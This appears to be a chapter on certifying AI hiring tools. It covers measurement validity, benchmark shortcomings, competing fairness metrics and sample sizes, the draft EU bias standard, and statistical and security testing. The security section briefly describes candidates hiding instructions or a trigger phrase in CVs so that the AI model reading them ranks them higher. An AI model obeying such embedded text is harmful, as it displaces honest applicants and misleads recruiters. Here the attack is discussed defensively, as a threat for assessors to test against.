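Random error makes a proxy look less closely related to its goal than it is. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out by how much in 1904:

r(observed) = r(true) × √(reliability of proxy × reliability of goal measure)

Each measurement can be treated as a true value plus a random error. Reliability is the share of the variation in the measurements that comes from the true values. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true values, they don't change how the two measurements vary together, but they make each measurement more spread out. A correlation is the shared variation divided by the product of the two spreads, so the errors bring it closer to zero.

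Suppose the true correlation between what a hiring tool measures and how well people do the job is 0.70. The tool's score has a reliability of 0.8, because small changes in a CV's wording affect the score. Supervisors' ratings of job performance have a reliability of 0.6, because supervisors disagree. The observed correlation will be 0.70 × √(0.8 × 0.6), or about 0.485. The score will seem to account for about 24% of the variation in performance, although what the tool measures accounts for 49%.

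With these reliabilities, even a perfect proxy would show a correlation of only 0.69, so a certification scheme that required 0.7 would tend to fail every tool. Dividing the observed correlation by √0.48 recovers the true one, but it removes the noise in both the tool's score and the supervisors' ratings. Employers make decisions with the tool's actual score, noise included, so a certifier should correct only for the noise in the ratings. That gives 0.485 ÷ √0.6, or about 0.63. The certifier also has to check the reliabilities, since a vendor that understates them gets a higher corrected correlation.

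Other errors make a proxy look better than it is. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, use a standard result about leaving a variable out of a regression:

apparent effect − true effect = effect of the omitted variable × (its covariance with the included variable ÷ the variance of the included variable)

Suppose one extra point on the hiring score goes with a real improvement of 0.2 in performance ratings. Managers also give better assignments to people with higher scores. Each extra point raises assignment quality by 0.4 units, and each unit raises ratings by 0.5. An analyst who ignores assignments will find an effect of 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, twice the real one, and collecting more data of the same kind will not correct the error.

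Neither formula can make up for the missing data on people who were not hired. A study of current staff leaves out the candidates the tool rejected, the people the criterion was supposed to protect.

### How well validated are tests of AI?

A certifier who uses an established test still needs to check what it measures. For language models, most established tests are benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks with a way of scoring the answers. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks in 2025. According to Branford and Kraft's summary, more than half used a contested definition of what they measured or no definition at all, and slightly less than half came with no reported justification or evidence of construct validity. Branford and Kraft conclude that many benchmarks are "largely useless". This goes too far, because a test without published validation may still measure something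 real, but a certifier who relies on such a test has no published evidence that it measures what its name suggests.

Whole collections of tests have also had problems with content validity. The 2025 "Bench-2-CoP" study compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the capabilities and tendencies of AI models that concern EU regulators. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) reports that 61.6% of the relevant coverage went to models' tendency to make things up and 31.2% to the reliability of their performance. None went to evading human oversight, copying themselves or developing AI autonomously, so a regulator would learn nothing about those three from even a perfect score. Specialised tests outside the study may cover these gaps.

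McCormack and Bendechache (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, looked for ways to score AI systems on the seven requirements in the EU's ethics guidelines. They found well-developed measures for fairness but could offer only starting points for the other six. Schemes that claim to certify trustworthiness therefore probably measure some parts of it much better than others.

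Caban writes about testing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps. In such a test, one AI model may write the tasks, another play the user and a third judge the result, and the errors from each stage compound. If the tasks lose 30% of the valid signal, the simulated users 20% and the judging 25%, then 42% remains (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75). Errors would compound in the same way if a certifier tested a hiring tool on invented CVs and had an AI model grade the results.

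Caban rightly presents the multiplication as a conceptual bound, not a theorem. It assumes that the stages fail independently, and it multiplies figures that measure different things. Reliability also affects correlations through a square root, so a judging stage with a reliability of 0.75 would reduce a correlation by about 13%, not the 25% that direct multiplication implies. Caban could not calculate the total for any of the paper's five benchmark set-ups because none had a usable figure for the judging stage.

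The evidence on the separate stages is stronger. On one benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks. Of 55 papers on evaluating agents, 26 reported no measure of agreement between judges that corrects for chance. This correction matters because assessors can often agree by chance. If two assessors each pass 95% of hiring tools at random, they will agree on 90.5% of them (0.95² + 0.05²). Cohen's kappa, a common correction, subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides the result by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. An observed agreement of 91% then gives a kappa of about 0.05, which is barely better than chance.

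Caban proposes a minimum of 0.80, on a related scale, for scores that decide whether a system complies with rules. In one study the paper cites, three psychiatrists rated AI answers about mental health and agreed less often than chance would predict. In such cases, Caban advises defining the construct better instead of lowering the minimum, and certifiers of fairness will probably need to do the same.

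Repeated assessments can agree perfectly without measuring what they are meant to. A rule that marks any answer containing "Paris" as correct will give the same result every time, but it will accept an answer that says Paris is not the capital of France.

### A Validity Case for the hiring tool

Mukundan and colleagues propose a document called a Validity Case, in which an institution states the exact claim on which it bases a decision, gives the evidence for that claim and accepts limits on its use. They derive the duty to write one from a 2017 judgment on privacy by India's Supreme Court, but the method does not depend on Indian law. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act already requires vendors of high-risk systems to consider what their data are supposed to measure, and the American standards agency NIST recommends similar checks in voluntary guidance.

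Mukundan and colleagues give the example of an employer that wants to reject candidates automatically if a model predicts they will leave within a year. Its managers take this prediction as a sign of poor diligence. Even if the prediction is accurate, staff may leave because of bad working conditions or stay because they have no alternative. Let p(o) be the distribution of everything the employer can observe and z a hidden trait such as diligence. Any rule q(z | o) for inferring the trait gives a combined model, p(o) × q(z | o), that fits the observations equally well, so more records of the same kind cannot show which rule is right. The employer needs a different kind of evidence or an assumption it can defend. Mukundan and colleagues would have it withdraw the claim about diligence and delay automatic rejection until it has evidence about the full range of applicants and the effects of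 the policy.

A Validity Case answers seven questions. The draft below answers them for the 0.8 criterion, assuming that a pass under the scheme is meant to show employers that the tool does not turn away suitable women more often than suitable men.

| Question | Draft answer |
|---|---|
| What claim will support the decision? | With the vendor's standard settings, the tool turns away suitable women no more often than suitable men who apply for office jobs. Employers will rely on this when they choose a tool. |
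| Do the observations support that meaning? | Only indirectly, because the ratio counts all candidates, suitable or not. To find out, 300 randomly chosen candidates, including rejected ones, do a sample of the work. |
| What could undermine the inference? | Women and men in the pool may differ in experience. The work sample may favour people who have held the same job. Some candidates will decline to take part. |
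| Why does the evidence apply here? | It applies to office jobs at employers like those in the test. It does not cover nurses, or employers that change the settings. |
| What reliance is justified? | Employers may use a pass to screen out tools with very unequal selection rates. They may not treat it as proof that rejected women were unsuitable. |
| Who must answer a challenge? | The vendor answers for the test, and the employer for its settings and cut-off. A named reviewer can set a score aside and reopen an application. |
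| When must reliance change? | After a new version, a new type of job, or complaints that point to a pattern. The certifier can suspend the certificate. |

The assessor then reaches one of four findings. The claim may have no defensible meaning, in which case the institution must rewrite or withdraw it. The evidence may be insufficient, may support a limited use, or may contradict the claim. The tool in the earlier example only just reached a ratio of 0.8, and it put forward 50% of the suitable women and 70% of the suitable men. That contradicts the claim in the first row, so the scheme would have to stop making it. The scheme could still truthfully say that the tool put women forward at 0.8 times the rate for men in a particular test, but that statement would be much less useful for marketing.

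Even this modest plan might be inconclusive. If 60 women and 60 men in the sample turned out to be suitable, a 20-point gap between them would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 37 points. The certifier would know there was probably a gap, but not whether it was trivial or very large. The work sample also needs validating, as Mukundan and colleagues say of any replacement for an AI score.

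The proposal for Validity Cases acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that they work, and that a completed template gives no assurance by itself. Assessors might disagree about what counts as sufficient evidence, and vendors could learn to write persuasive answers, as with Fraunhofer's catalogue. Validity Cases have an advantage over the EU's self-assessment questionnaire because a bad answer has a consequence. The first row of the template may be worth the effort alone, since the people running a scheme have to write down what they want buyers to believe.

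Some claims would pass, and Mukundan and colleagues give the example of software that detects a diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The disease has a clinical definition and visible signs, and a study found that the software agreed well with eye specialists. That supports a claim about detecting the disease, but a clinic would need more evidence before letting the software decide on treatment.

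### Can anyone validate a contested value?

Doctors largely agree on what diabetic eye disease is, but people disagree about what fairness is, so one might object that no criterion for it can ever be valid.

Cronbach and Meehl imagined two psychologists, one who uses "aggressiveness" to mean attacking people and another who includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not. They concluded that a test's author must state the theory clearly enough for others to accept or reject it, and that a user who rejects the theory cannot accept the validation. Validation is therefore always relative to a definition. It can show that a criterion fails to measure fairness as its designers defined it, but not that their definition is right.

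Jacobs and Wallach similarly argue that many disputes about fairness in software seem to be about formulas but are really about values, and that presenting them as mathematics shuts out the people the software affects. They would allow several definitions of fairness to coexist as long as everyone says which one they are measuring.

Messick counts consequences as part of validity, which makes the division less clear because somebody has to judge whether the consequences are acceptable. Some testing specialists have objected that consequences are important but are not a matter of validity. If a criterion leads vendors to turn away older candidates, the certifier has to deal with that whether or not it is called a validity problem.

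The disagreement also matters less in practice than the objection implies. Spending failed as a measure of medical need whether the researchers looked at chronic conditions or at biological measurements. Similarly, a hiring criterion that did badly under every definition its critics and defenders proposed would be a bad criterion, whichever definition is best. Where the definitions lead to different results, the certificate should state which one the scheme used, so that a works council with another view of fairness can see that the evidence does not address it.

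## Can fairness be turned into a pass mark?

After choosing a definition of fairness, the people who run a scheme still need a number that separates a pass from a fail. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for jobs through the hiring tool. In each group, 50 are qualified, meaning they could do the job well. The tool selects 45 qualified and 5 unqualified people from group A, and 30 qualified and 12 unqualified people from group B.

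| Measure | How to calculate it | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | People selected ÷ all candidates | 50% | 42% |
| Miss rate (false negative rate) | Qualified people turned away ÷ all qualified people | 10% | 40% |
| False positive rate | Unqualified people selected ÷ all unqualified people | 10% | 24% |
| Precision | Qualified people selected ÷ everyone selected | 90% | 71% |

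The impact ratio is the lower selection rate divided by the higher one, here 42 ÷ 50 = 0.84. Under the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning of possible discrimination, so this tool passes. But it misses qualified people in group B four times as often as in group A.

The 12 unqualified people selected from group B help the tool pass. If it had selected only 5 unqualified people from group B, as it did from group A, the ratio would be 35 ÷ 50 = 0.70 and the tool would fail. A vendor can therefore raise a failing ratio by selecting more people from group B, whether or not they are qualified.

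The other usual definitions of fairness use the other rows. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates, or an impact ratio of exactly 1. Equal error rates means the same miss rate and the same false positive rate in both groups, and "equal opportunity" is a weaker version that covers only the miss rate. Predictive parity requires equal precision. Calibration concerns the scores themselves:

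P(qualified | score s, group A) = P(qualified | score s, group B), for every score s

Under calibration, if 60% of people in group A who score 7 are qualified, 60% of those in group B who score 7 should be too. Predictive parity requires the same share of selected candidates to be qualified in each group. A calibrated tool can still fail this test, because one group's selected candidates may mostly have scores just above the cut-off.

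Candidates who could do the job have most reason to care about the miss rate, and employers about precision.

### Why 0.8?

New York City's law on auditing hiring tools also uses impact ratios, and the four-fifths threshold is common in American finance. In the discussion paper *Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector*, Chhun, Fliche and Uri (2026), who work for the French financial supervisor, trace the threshold to legal pragmatism. They find no scientific basis for treating a 20% difference as the line between fair and unfair, and say researchers largely agree that no threshold suits every context.

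The rule works especially badly when selection rates are very high or very low. Chhun and colleagues give the example of consumer credit, where lenders approve about 95% of applications and a difference of 20% between groups is very unlikely. A bank that approves 98% of one group and 90% of another has a ratio of 0.92 and passes, although it refuses the second group five times as often. An employer that interviews 5 of 200 men and 3 of 200 women has a ratio of 0.6 and fails, but would pass if it interviewed one more woman.

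### Why a tool cannot satisfy every measure

In the example above, half of each group was qualified, but the shares can differ, for instance because of past discrimination. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, imagines 100 candidates in blue shoes, of whom 50 are qualified, and 100 in red shoes, of whom 20 are. Suppose a tool selects 80% of the qualified people in each group and 10% of the unqualified people in blue shoes. The vendor must still decide how many unqualified people in red shoes the tool may select.

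| | Blue shoes | Red shoes, equal error rates | Red shoes, equal precision | Red shoes, impact ratio of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified people selected | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Unqualified people selected | 5 of 50 | 8 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 2.5% | 25% |
| Precision | 89% | 67% | 89% | 44% |
| Impact ratio | | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

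Every version for red shoes meets only one definition of fairness. If error rates are equal, employers will find that a recommended candidate in red shoes is less likely to be qualified than one in blue shoes, and may start to give the recommendations less weight. Equal precision avoids that, but unqualified people in red shoes are then recommended a quarter as often as unqualified people in blue shoes.

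Better engineering will not remove this conflict unless the tool stops making mistakes. If a share p of a group is qualified, the tool correctly selects p × (1 − miss rate) of the group. For each of those people it also selects (1 − precision) ÷ precision unqualified people, by the definition of precision. Dividing by the unqualified share of the group, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

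If two groups have the same precision and the same miss rate but a different p, their false positive rates have to differ.

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) used this identity to explain a dispute about COMPAS, an American tool that predicts reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to be labelled high-risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk label was equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova's analysis of 6,150 defendants supports both claims. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants. At these rates, if precision and miss rates were equal for both groups, the false positive rate would have to be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants.

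Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They required a strict form of calibration, in which 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 are qualified, and so on for every score. Qualified people also had to have the same average score, x, in both groups, and unqualified people the same average score, y. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to the share of the group that is qualified, so:

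p·x + (1 − p)·y = p, and therefore y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x)

The same x and y can satisfy this for two different values of p only if x = 1 and y = 0, meaning the tool is never wrong. Otherwise, the conditions are compatible only when both groups have the same share of qualified people.

A scheme that required exact equality on every measure would therefore fail every imperfect tool wherever the groups differ in this share. The more honest vendors might fail first, because a vendor can hide a conflict by choosing test candidates so that the shares match.

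Tolerances help when the two groups have similar shares of qualified people. Suppose 50% of one group and 45% of the other are qualified, and in both groups the tool misses 20% of the qualified people and selects 10% of the unqualified. Precision is then 89% and 87%, and the impact ratio is 0.92. A scheme that allowed gaps of five percentage points could therefore require both equal error rates and equal precision. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool can come close to meeting all their conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the shares are nearly equal. In Napolitano's example the shares are far apart, so the people writing the scheme would have to choose between equal error rates and equal precision.

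None of this excuses the vendor of the first tool. Half of each group was qualified, so the mathematics did not force the tool to miss 40% of the qualified people in group B.

Equality between groups is also not enough to protect anyone. The vendor could equalise the miss rates by missing 40% of the qualified people in group A as well. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that when the groups have equal shares of qualified people, a tool can meet all three of their conditions by giving everybody the same score. A scheme that aims to have fewer qualified people lose a chance at a job needs to limit each group's miss rate as well as the gap between them.

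### Choosing between equally accurate tools

The first tool made 42 mistakes about 200 people, so it was 79% accurate. Another tool might reject 10 qualified people and select 11 unqualified people in each group. It would also make 42 mistakes and be 79% accurate, but its error rates would be the same for both groups and its impact ratio would be 1. It would reject five fewer qualified people overall, although it would reject five more in group A. A vendor that looks only at accuracy has no reason to prefer either tool.

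Whether a vendor can find the second tool depends on its data and methods. Chhun and colleagues report that studies disagree about whether fairness and accuracy must conflict. Some treat a trade-off as unavoidable when groups differ, because a fairness constraint limits what a model can use. Others find that better data, different variables or other training methods can improve both, or at least reduce the conflict. Chhun and colleagues suggest that companies show they have actively looked for such improvements. They also want companies that train their own models to report how much the fairness results vary between training runs that differ only in their random starting point.

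That information would help an assessor. If a vendor trained 20 versions with the same accuracy, and the gap in miss rates ranged from 5 to 30 percentage points, the vendor would need a good reason for selling the one with the 30-point gap. The smallest gap may be partly due to luck, though, so the assessor should measure that version again on candidates whose data wasn't used to choose it.

Vendors also have to choose which measure to improve. Chhun and colleagues think demographic parity suits groups with similar levels of risk, and they conclude from their analysis of French and European law that there is no general duty to achieve it in finance. For other cases, they recommend asking which mistake matters more. Equal precision suits decisions where wrongly granting a benefit is harmful, such as a loan the borrower cannot repay, while equal error rates suit decisions where the worst mistake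 is to exclude someone eligible. They also ask whether a difference between groups is a legitimate basis for the decision. If it results from past discrimination, equal error rates may be the better choice.

This suggests using the miss rate for the hiring tool. A recruiter can still turn down an unqualified candidate at interview, but will probably never meet a qualified one whom the tool ranked too low.

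### How many candidates does a test need?

Suppose an assessor tests the hiring tool on 50 women and 50 men, and it selects 16 of the women and 20 of the men. The impact ratio is exactly 0.80. The usual 95% confidence interval for a ratio starts from its logarithm:

ln(0.80) ± 1.96 × √(1/16 − 1/50 + 1/20 − 1/50)

Converted back into a ratio, the interval runs from about 0.47 to 1.36. The result is compatible with a tool that selects women at half the rate of men, and with one that favours women. With 1,000 people in each group and the same selection rates, the interval would run from 0.71 to 0.90, which is still too wide to show whether the tool meets the threshold.

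Small tests also fail good tools. If a tool really selected 40% of both women and men, a test with 50 of each would show one group's selection rate below 0.8 times the other's about a third of the time. A vendor whose tool failed could test again until it passed, unless the scheme counted every attempt.

Schemes can treat this uncertainty in two ways. An assessor might fail a tool only if the test shows a statistically significant difference. The tool with 16 women and 20 men would then pass, and vendors would benefit from testing as few people as possible. If the assessor instead requires the whole interval to lie within the tolerance, the same tool fails because the lower end is 0.47, and the vendor has a reason to collect more data. Chhun and colleagues' proposals are closer to the second approach. They call for a confidence interval for every measure and, wherever a company finds no significant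 gap, an estimate of the smallest gap it could have detected. With 50 people per group and selection rates near 40%, the smallest detectable gap would be around 25 to 30 percentage points.

Some measures need fewer people than others to detect a disparity. In the first example, the interval is about 0.62 to 1.14 for the impact ratio of 0.84, and about 14 to 46 points for the 30-point gap in miss rates. The gap in miss rates leaves little doubt that the tool treats qualified people in group B worse.

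Testing one characteristic at a time can hide a problem completely. Suppose younger women, older women, younger men and older men apply in equal numbers, and the tool selects 40% of the younger women and older men but only 20% of the older women and younger men. Its selection rate is 30% for women, for men, for younger people and for older people, so the impact ratios for sex and age are both 1. Yet an older woman is half as likely to be selected as an older man. In workshops with French banks and insurers, the supervisor found that companies almost always looked at one characteristic at a time, although researchers tend to favour testing combinations.

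Combinations make the groups smaller and the intervals wider. Chhun and colleagues advise setting a minimum group size for each case and merging groups that are too small. They warn that the popular minimum of 30 people guarantees nothing. Software can also search for the combinations with the largest gaps, which can find groups that nobody thought to check. But a search of hundreds of small groups will also find gaps due to chance, so those results need a second test too.

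### European law has no threshold to copy

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020) argue in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* that EU discrimination law deliberately gives certifiers no fixed limit on how large a gap between groups can be. Courts decide case by case which group is at a disadvantage, whom to compare it with, how serious the harm is and which statistics count as evidence. The size of gap they accept depends on factors such as the type of harm, whether it affects a minority and whether it reflects a wider injustice in that country. Wachter and colleagues call this "contextual equality". They think a company that fixes a metric and a threshold in its software takes over a judgment that belongs to the courts.

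This is a strong objection to any certificate that declares a tool non-discriminatory. A tool with a ratio of 0.85 could still break the law, and one with 0.75 could be lawful if the employer had a good enough justification.

However, Wachter and colleagues provide much of the case for fixed measures. They report that the case-by-case approach has produced contradictory tests and uneven protection across Europe. Without common measures, a company can pick the measure that makes its system look best. People may never notice that software has discriminated against them. Common statistics would let regulators compare vendors and give candidates evidence to bring to court.

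Facebook's online job advertisements are a good example. According to Napolitano, the campaign group Global Witness found that women made up 93% of the people in France who saw an advertisement for preschool teachers and 6% of those who saw one for mechanics, although the advertisers had not targeted either gender. Equality bodies in the Netherlands and France found the system discriminatory in 2025. Meta, Facebook's owner, rejected the French decision and argued that its software reaches the people most likely to be interested. The choice of threshold hardly matters when the gaps are this large, but someone still has to measure them, as the campaign group did here.

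Wachter and colleagues propose a common statistic, conditional demographic disparity, and would leave its interpretation to judges. It compares a group's share of the rejected candidates with its share of the accepted ones, among people who are alike in some relevant respect. Suppose an employer has two vacancies:

| | Women selected | Men selected |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 10 of 20 | 40 of 80 |
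| Designer | 8 of 80 | 2 of 20 |
| Both together | 18 of 100 | 42 of 100 |

Across the two vacancies, women are 59% of the rejected candidates but only 30% of the accepted ones, and the impact ratio is 0.43. Within each vacancy, women's share is the same among rejected and accepted candidates, so the conditional disparity is zero. The overall gap arises because most women applied for the job with fewer places.

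Someone still has to decide which respects are relevant. Comparing people who applied for the same vacancy seems uncontroversial, but comparing only people with equal experience could hide unfairness to women who took career breaks. A common statistic therefore makes the dispute easier to see but does not settle it.

How statistical measures of fairness relate to discrimination law is still unsettled. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) finds that computer scientists and courts often leave their value judgments unstated. Equinet's *How to use the AIA to investigate AI bias and discrimination* (2025), a guide for national equality bodies, lists unclear thresholds, missing data and the fit between fairness measures and law among the open problems. In workshops run by Chhun and colleagues, banks and insurers had high expectations that public authorities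 would clarify what fairness requires.

A reasonable compromise is for a scheme to specify the measures and the form of the evidence, and to require the vendor to explain a bad result. The scheme can still set a pass mark, as long as it certifies only that the tool stayed within a stated tolerance, not that it complies with discrimination law.

### The draft European standard lets the vendor choose

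The European standard meant to tell vendors how to test for bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft, whereas the standard on quality management, EN 18286, is finished, and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, according to Napolitano. In *Standardised bias?*, Davis and Schmidt (2025) warned that the committee could produce a text too vague to guide anyone or too prescriptive for the variety of AI systems and social values. They noted that the existing European technical documents on data quality and bias had not addressed what bias is or how to reduce it properly. A technical report from the two European standards bodies, CEN/CLC (2023), describes demographic parity, equality of opportunity and other measures of fairness.

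The committee kept its drafts confidential until the public enquiry opened in October 2026. *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps produce, mentions a three-day workshop on the draft in Delft in January 2026, but gives only the draft's scope. Napolitano's opinion piece has the most detailed public account of the draft's contents.

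According to Napolitano, the draft accepts that vendors cannot optimise every measure at once. A vendor must identify the groups at risk, starting with the grounds in Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which include sex, ethnic origin, disability and age. For each risk, it must choose a measure, justify the choice and set an error tolerance before testing. It records all this in a "bias profile", which becomes part of the technical documentation. The vendor has the burden of proving that the system is acceptable. The draft requires tests of the data and the system's output, but only recommends testing real-world outcomes.

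This is better than Fraunhofer's catalogue in one important respect, because the vendor has to set its tolerance before it sees the results. The burden of proof could also discourage tests on very small samples, if assessors apply it to the whole confidence interval.

The draft still has no pass mark of its own. The vendor of the first tool could choose the impact ratio, set a tolerance of 0.8, justify both by pointing to American practice and report 0.84. Whether that justification would be good enough depends on the assessor, and vendors of hiring tools assess themselves. Authorities can demand the bias profile later, but Napolitano points out that candidates have no right to see in advance which measure a vendor chose or what gap it considers acceptable.

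The draft's scope may cause another problem. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the notice of the draft from DIN, the German standards body, the scope includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". A vendor might specify that its tool should favour uninterrupted careers, then argue that the resulting gap between women and men is intended and so outside the standard. Discrimination law would still apply, and the full text may well deal with this case, but commenters should check that it does.

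### What a better criterion would require

Even a well-chosen measure fails if the vendor mislabels who is qualified. Suppose the vendor of the first tool takes its labels from recruiters' past judgments. The recruiters recognised all 50 qualified people in group A but only 33 of the 50 in group B, including the 30 whom the tool selected. The tool then appears to miss 3 of 33 qualified people in group B, or 9%, against 10% in group A. It passes a test for equal miss rates even though it misses 20 of the 50 qualified people in group B, or 40%. The labels also make group B look less qualified, which gives the vendor a mathematical excuse for any other gap.

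Mukundan and colleagues distinguish three faults in such records. A record may be inaccurate, may accurately describe something other than the intended quality, or may cover only some of the people. Performance ratings can have all three, and correcting one does not correct the others.

The certification scheme for hiring tools could replace the 0.8 criterion with something like this:

| Part of the criterion | What the vendor would have to provide |
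|---|---|
| Measure | The miss rate for each group at the cut-off scores employers actually use, with reasons for any other measure it prefers |
| Threshold, fixed before testing | No group's miss rate above 25%, and a gap between groups whose 95% interval stays below 10 percentage points |
| Groups | Sex, age and, where candidates agree to state it, ethnic origin, plus combinations that are large enough to test |
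| Who counts as qualified | Results of a work sample from randomly chosen candidates, including rejected ones, marked by people who know neither the candidate's group nor the tool's score |
| Data from use | Selection rates from employers every six months, and a new work sample if a rate changes sharply |

The limits of 25% and 10 points are only examples. With these limits, the first tool would fail because its miss rate in group B is 40%.

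Cut-off scores belong in the criterion because, as Chhun and colleagues note, settings such as the decision threshold and the degree of automation can affect fairness as much as the algorithm does. Chouldechova found unequal error rates in COMPAS at every cut-off she examined, but another tool might be fair at one cut-off and unfair at another. Data from use would show which cut-offs employers choose and how the mix of candidates changes. The impact ratio is useful here because employers can calculate it from ordinary records, and the certifier can use an unexpected fall to decide where to look.

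The work samples would be the expensive part. Even if the tool missed 20% of qualified people in both groups and the observed gap was zero, the assessor would need about 123 qualified people in each group to keep the interval within 10 points. If half the candidates are qualified, nearly 500 people would have to complete a work sample to compare just two groups. A vendor with hundreds of customers could probably afford that for its most common job types, while smaller vendors might have to share a panel of candidates run by the certifier.

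## What can a security test establish?

Every fairness test described so far assumes that candidates send the hiring tool ordinary CVs. A few candidates may try to trick it, for example by including instructions in their CVs for the AI model that reads them. If that works, an unsuitable candidate moves up the list and may push an honest one below the recruiter's cut-off.

Reliability in ordinary use and security against attack require different evidence. Ordinary failures happen at some rate, which an assessor can estimate from a sample. Attackers look for an input that makes the tool fail and then use it on purpose, so security depends much more on how hard such inputs are to find than on how rare they are.

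### Random tests for ordinary use

Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, want certification to rest on random testing, much as regulators rely on randomised trials of medicines. They argue that nobody can predict a complex model's behaviour from its training, and that a model may handle three or four inputs correctly and fail on another that lies between them.

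Under the proposal, the vendor first defines the domain of application precisely enough for someone else to draw random cases from it. For example, the domain might be all applications that employers in Germany, France or Poland received for office jobs in the past three months as PDF or Word files, since "recruitment" alone would be too vague. The vendor also sets minimum performance requirements, based on an analysis of the harm each kind of failure could do. The assessor then draws independent cases from the domain and counts the failures.

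Nessler and colleagues reject fixed test sets for certification because no information about the test cases may reach the developers. Once a certificate is worth money, nobody can rule out that part of a fixed set will end up in the training data. They also consider the AI Act's phrase "sufficiently representative" meaningless for test data unless someone draws the data at random from a defined domain after training.

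They were criticising a 2023 draft of the Act, and they work for the three Austrian organisations behind the TRUSTED AI scheme, so they have an interest in a larger role for testing. Their argument about sampling is still sound, but they go too far in claiming that a trustworthy system differs from a careless one "exclusively" in how precisely its domain is defined and whether it was statistically tested there. They treat protection against attacks as important but secondary, which suits a machine that sorts factory parts better than a tool that reads job applications from strangers.

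### The rule of three

Suppose the hiring tool sometimes loses a candidate's whole work history when it reads a CV, and the vendor says this happens less than once in 10,000 CVs. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. The assessor looks for the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and for small p, p ≈ 3/n

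After n tests without a failure, an assessor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 tests without a failure.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | About 475 |
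| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | About 4,750 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | About 47,500 |

Someone also has to check each result, and at a minute per CV, 30,000 tests take 500 hours. Nessler and colleagues think this much work is often unavoidable, but they would let assessors test critical kinds of cases more often than they occur in use and correct for this in the calculation. For the hiring tool, these cases might be scanned CVs.

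Good tools can fail this test. A tool that loses the work history once in 100,000 CVs, a tenth of the limit, still has about a one-in-four chance of at least one failure in 30,000 tests. An assessor can plan a longer test that allows one failure, but must decide this beforehand. If the assessor instead extends the test after each failure until the tool passes, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

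The tests also have to be independent. If the 30,000 CVs use only 300 templates, and the tool reads either all the CVs with a given template correctly or none of them, the assessor has effectively run 300 tests and can only rule out failure rates above about 1 in 100.

The rule suits rare, clear-cut failures. It does not help when miss rates are around 20%, because even a good tool then makes many mistakes and the assessor needs an ordinary confidence interval.

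### Attackers and changed conditions

The bound applies only if each kind of case comes up about as often in use as in the test. Suppose a phrase makes the tool give any CV top marks, and one honest CV in a million contains it. A test of 30,000 random CVs has about a 3% chance of including the phrase. The tool will probably pass, and this failure is extremely rare in ordinary use. But a candidate who learns the phrase can make the tool fail every time, and can tell others.

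Adding random disturbances to a security test provides little evidence about deliberate attacks. The ZHAW scheme's trial with camera noise and changed brightness gave good evidence about how the program handles poor photographs, but weak evidence about how it handles photographs that someone has altered to fool it.

Conditions can also change without an attacker. If 5% of candidates start using a new CV-writing app, and the tool loses the work history in 1 of every 100 CVs from that app, those CVs alone bring the failure rate to 1 in 2,000, five times the limit in the vendor's claim. Nessler and colleagues point out that slight variations in training can produce very different models, so a new version of the model also ends the guarantee.

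### What security certificates and proofs cover

Common Criteria, an international standard, is the best-established way to certify a product's security. Governments have long used it for products such as smart cards and firewalls. The vendor writes a "security target", which lists the threats the product should resist, its security functions, and assumptions about its surroundings, such as that administrators are honest. A laboratory then evaluates one version of the product, in a specified configuration, against that document.

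The certificate usually gives an assurance level from 1 to 7, which describes how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product. A product at level 5 is not necessarily more secure than one at level 4, because its security target may be less ambitious. If the hiring tool's security target covered stolen passwords but not manipulated CVs, the tool could reach a high level and still follow an instruction in a CV.

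Every security patch creates a version that the laboratory has not evaluated. Certification bodies can extend a certificate to a changed product, but the process takes time, and an AI vendor may change its model several times a year.

AI schemes should copy one feature of Common Criteria, its rating of how capable an attacker the product withstood. Laboratories base this rating on the attacker's time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment, which makes it much more informative than simply calling the product "secure".

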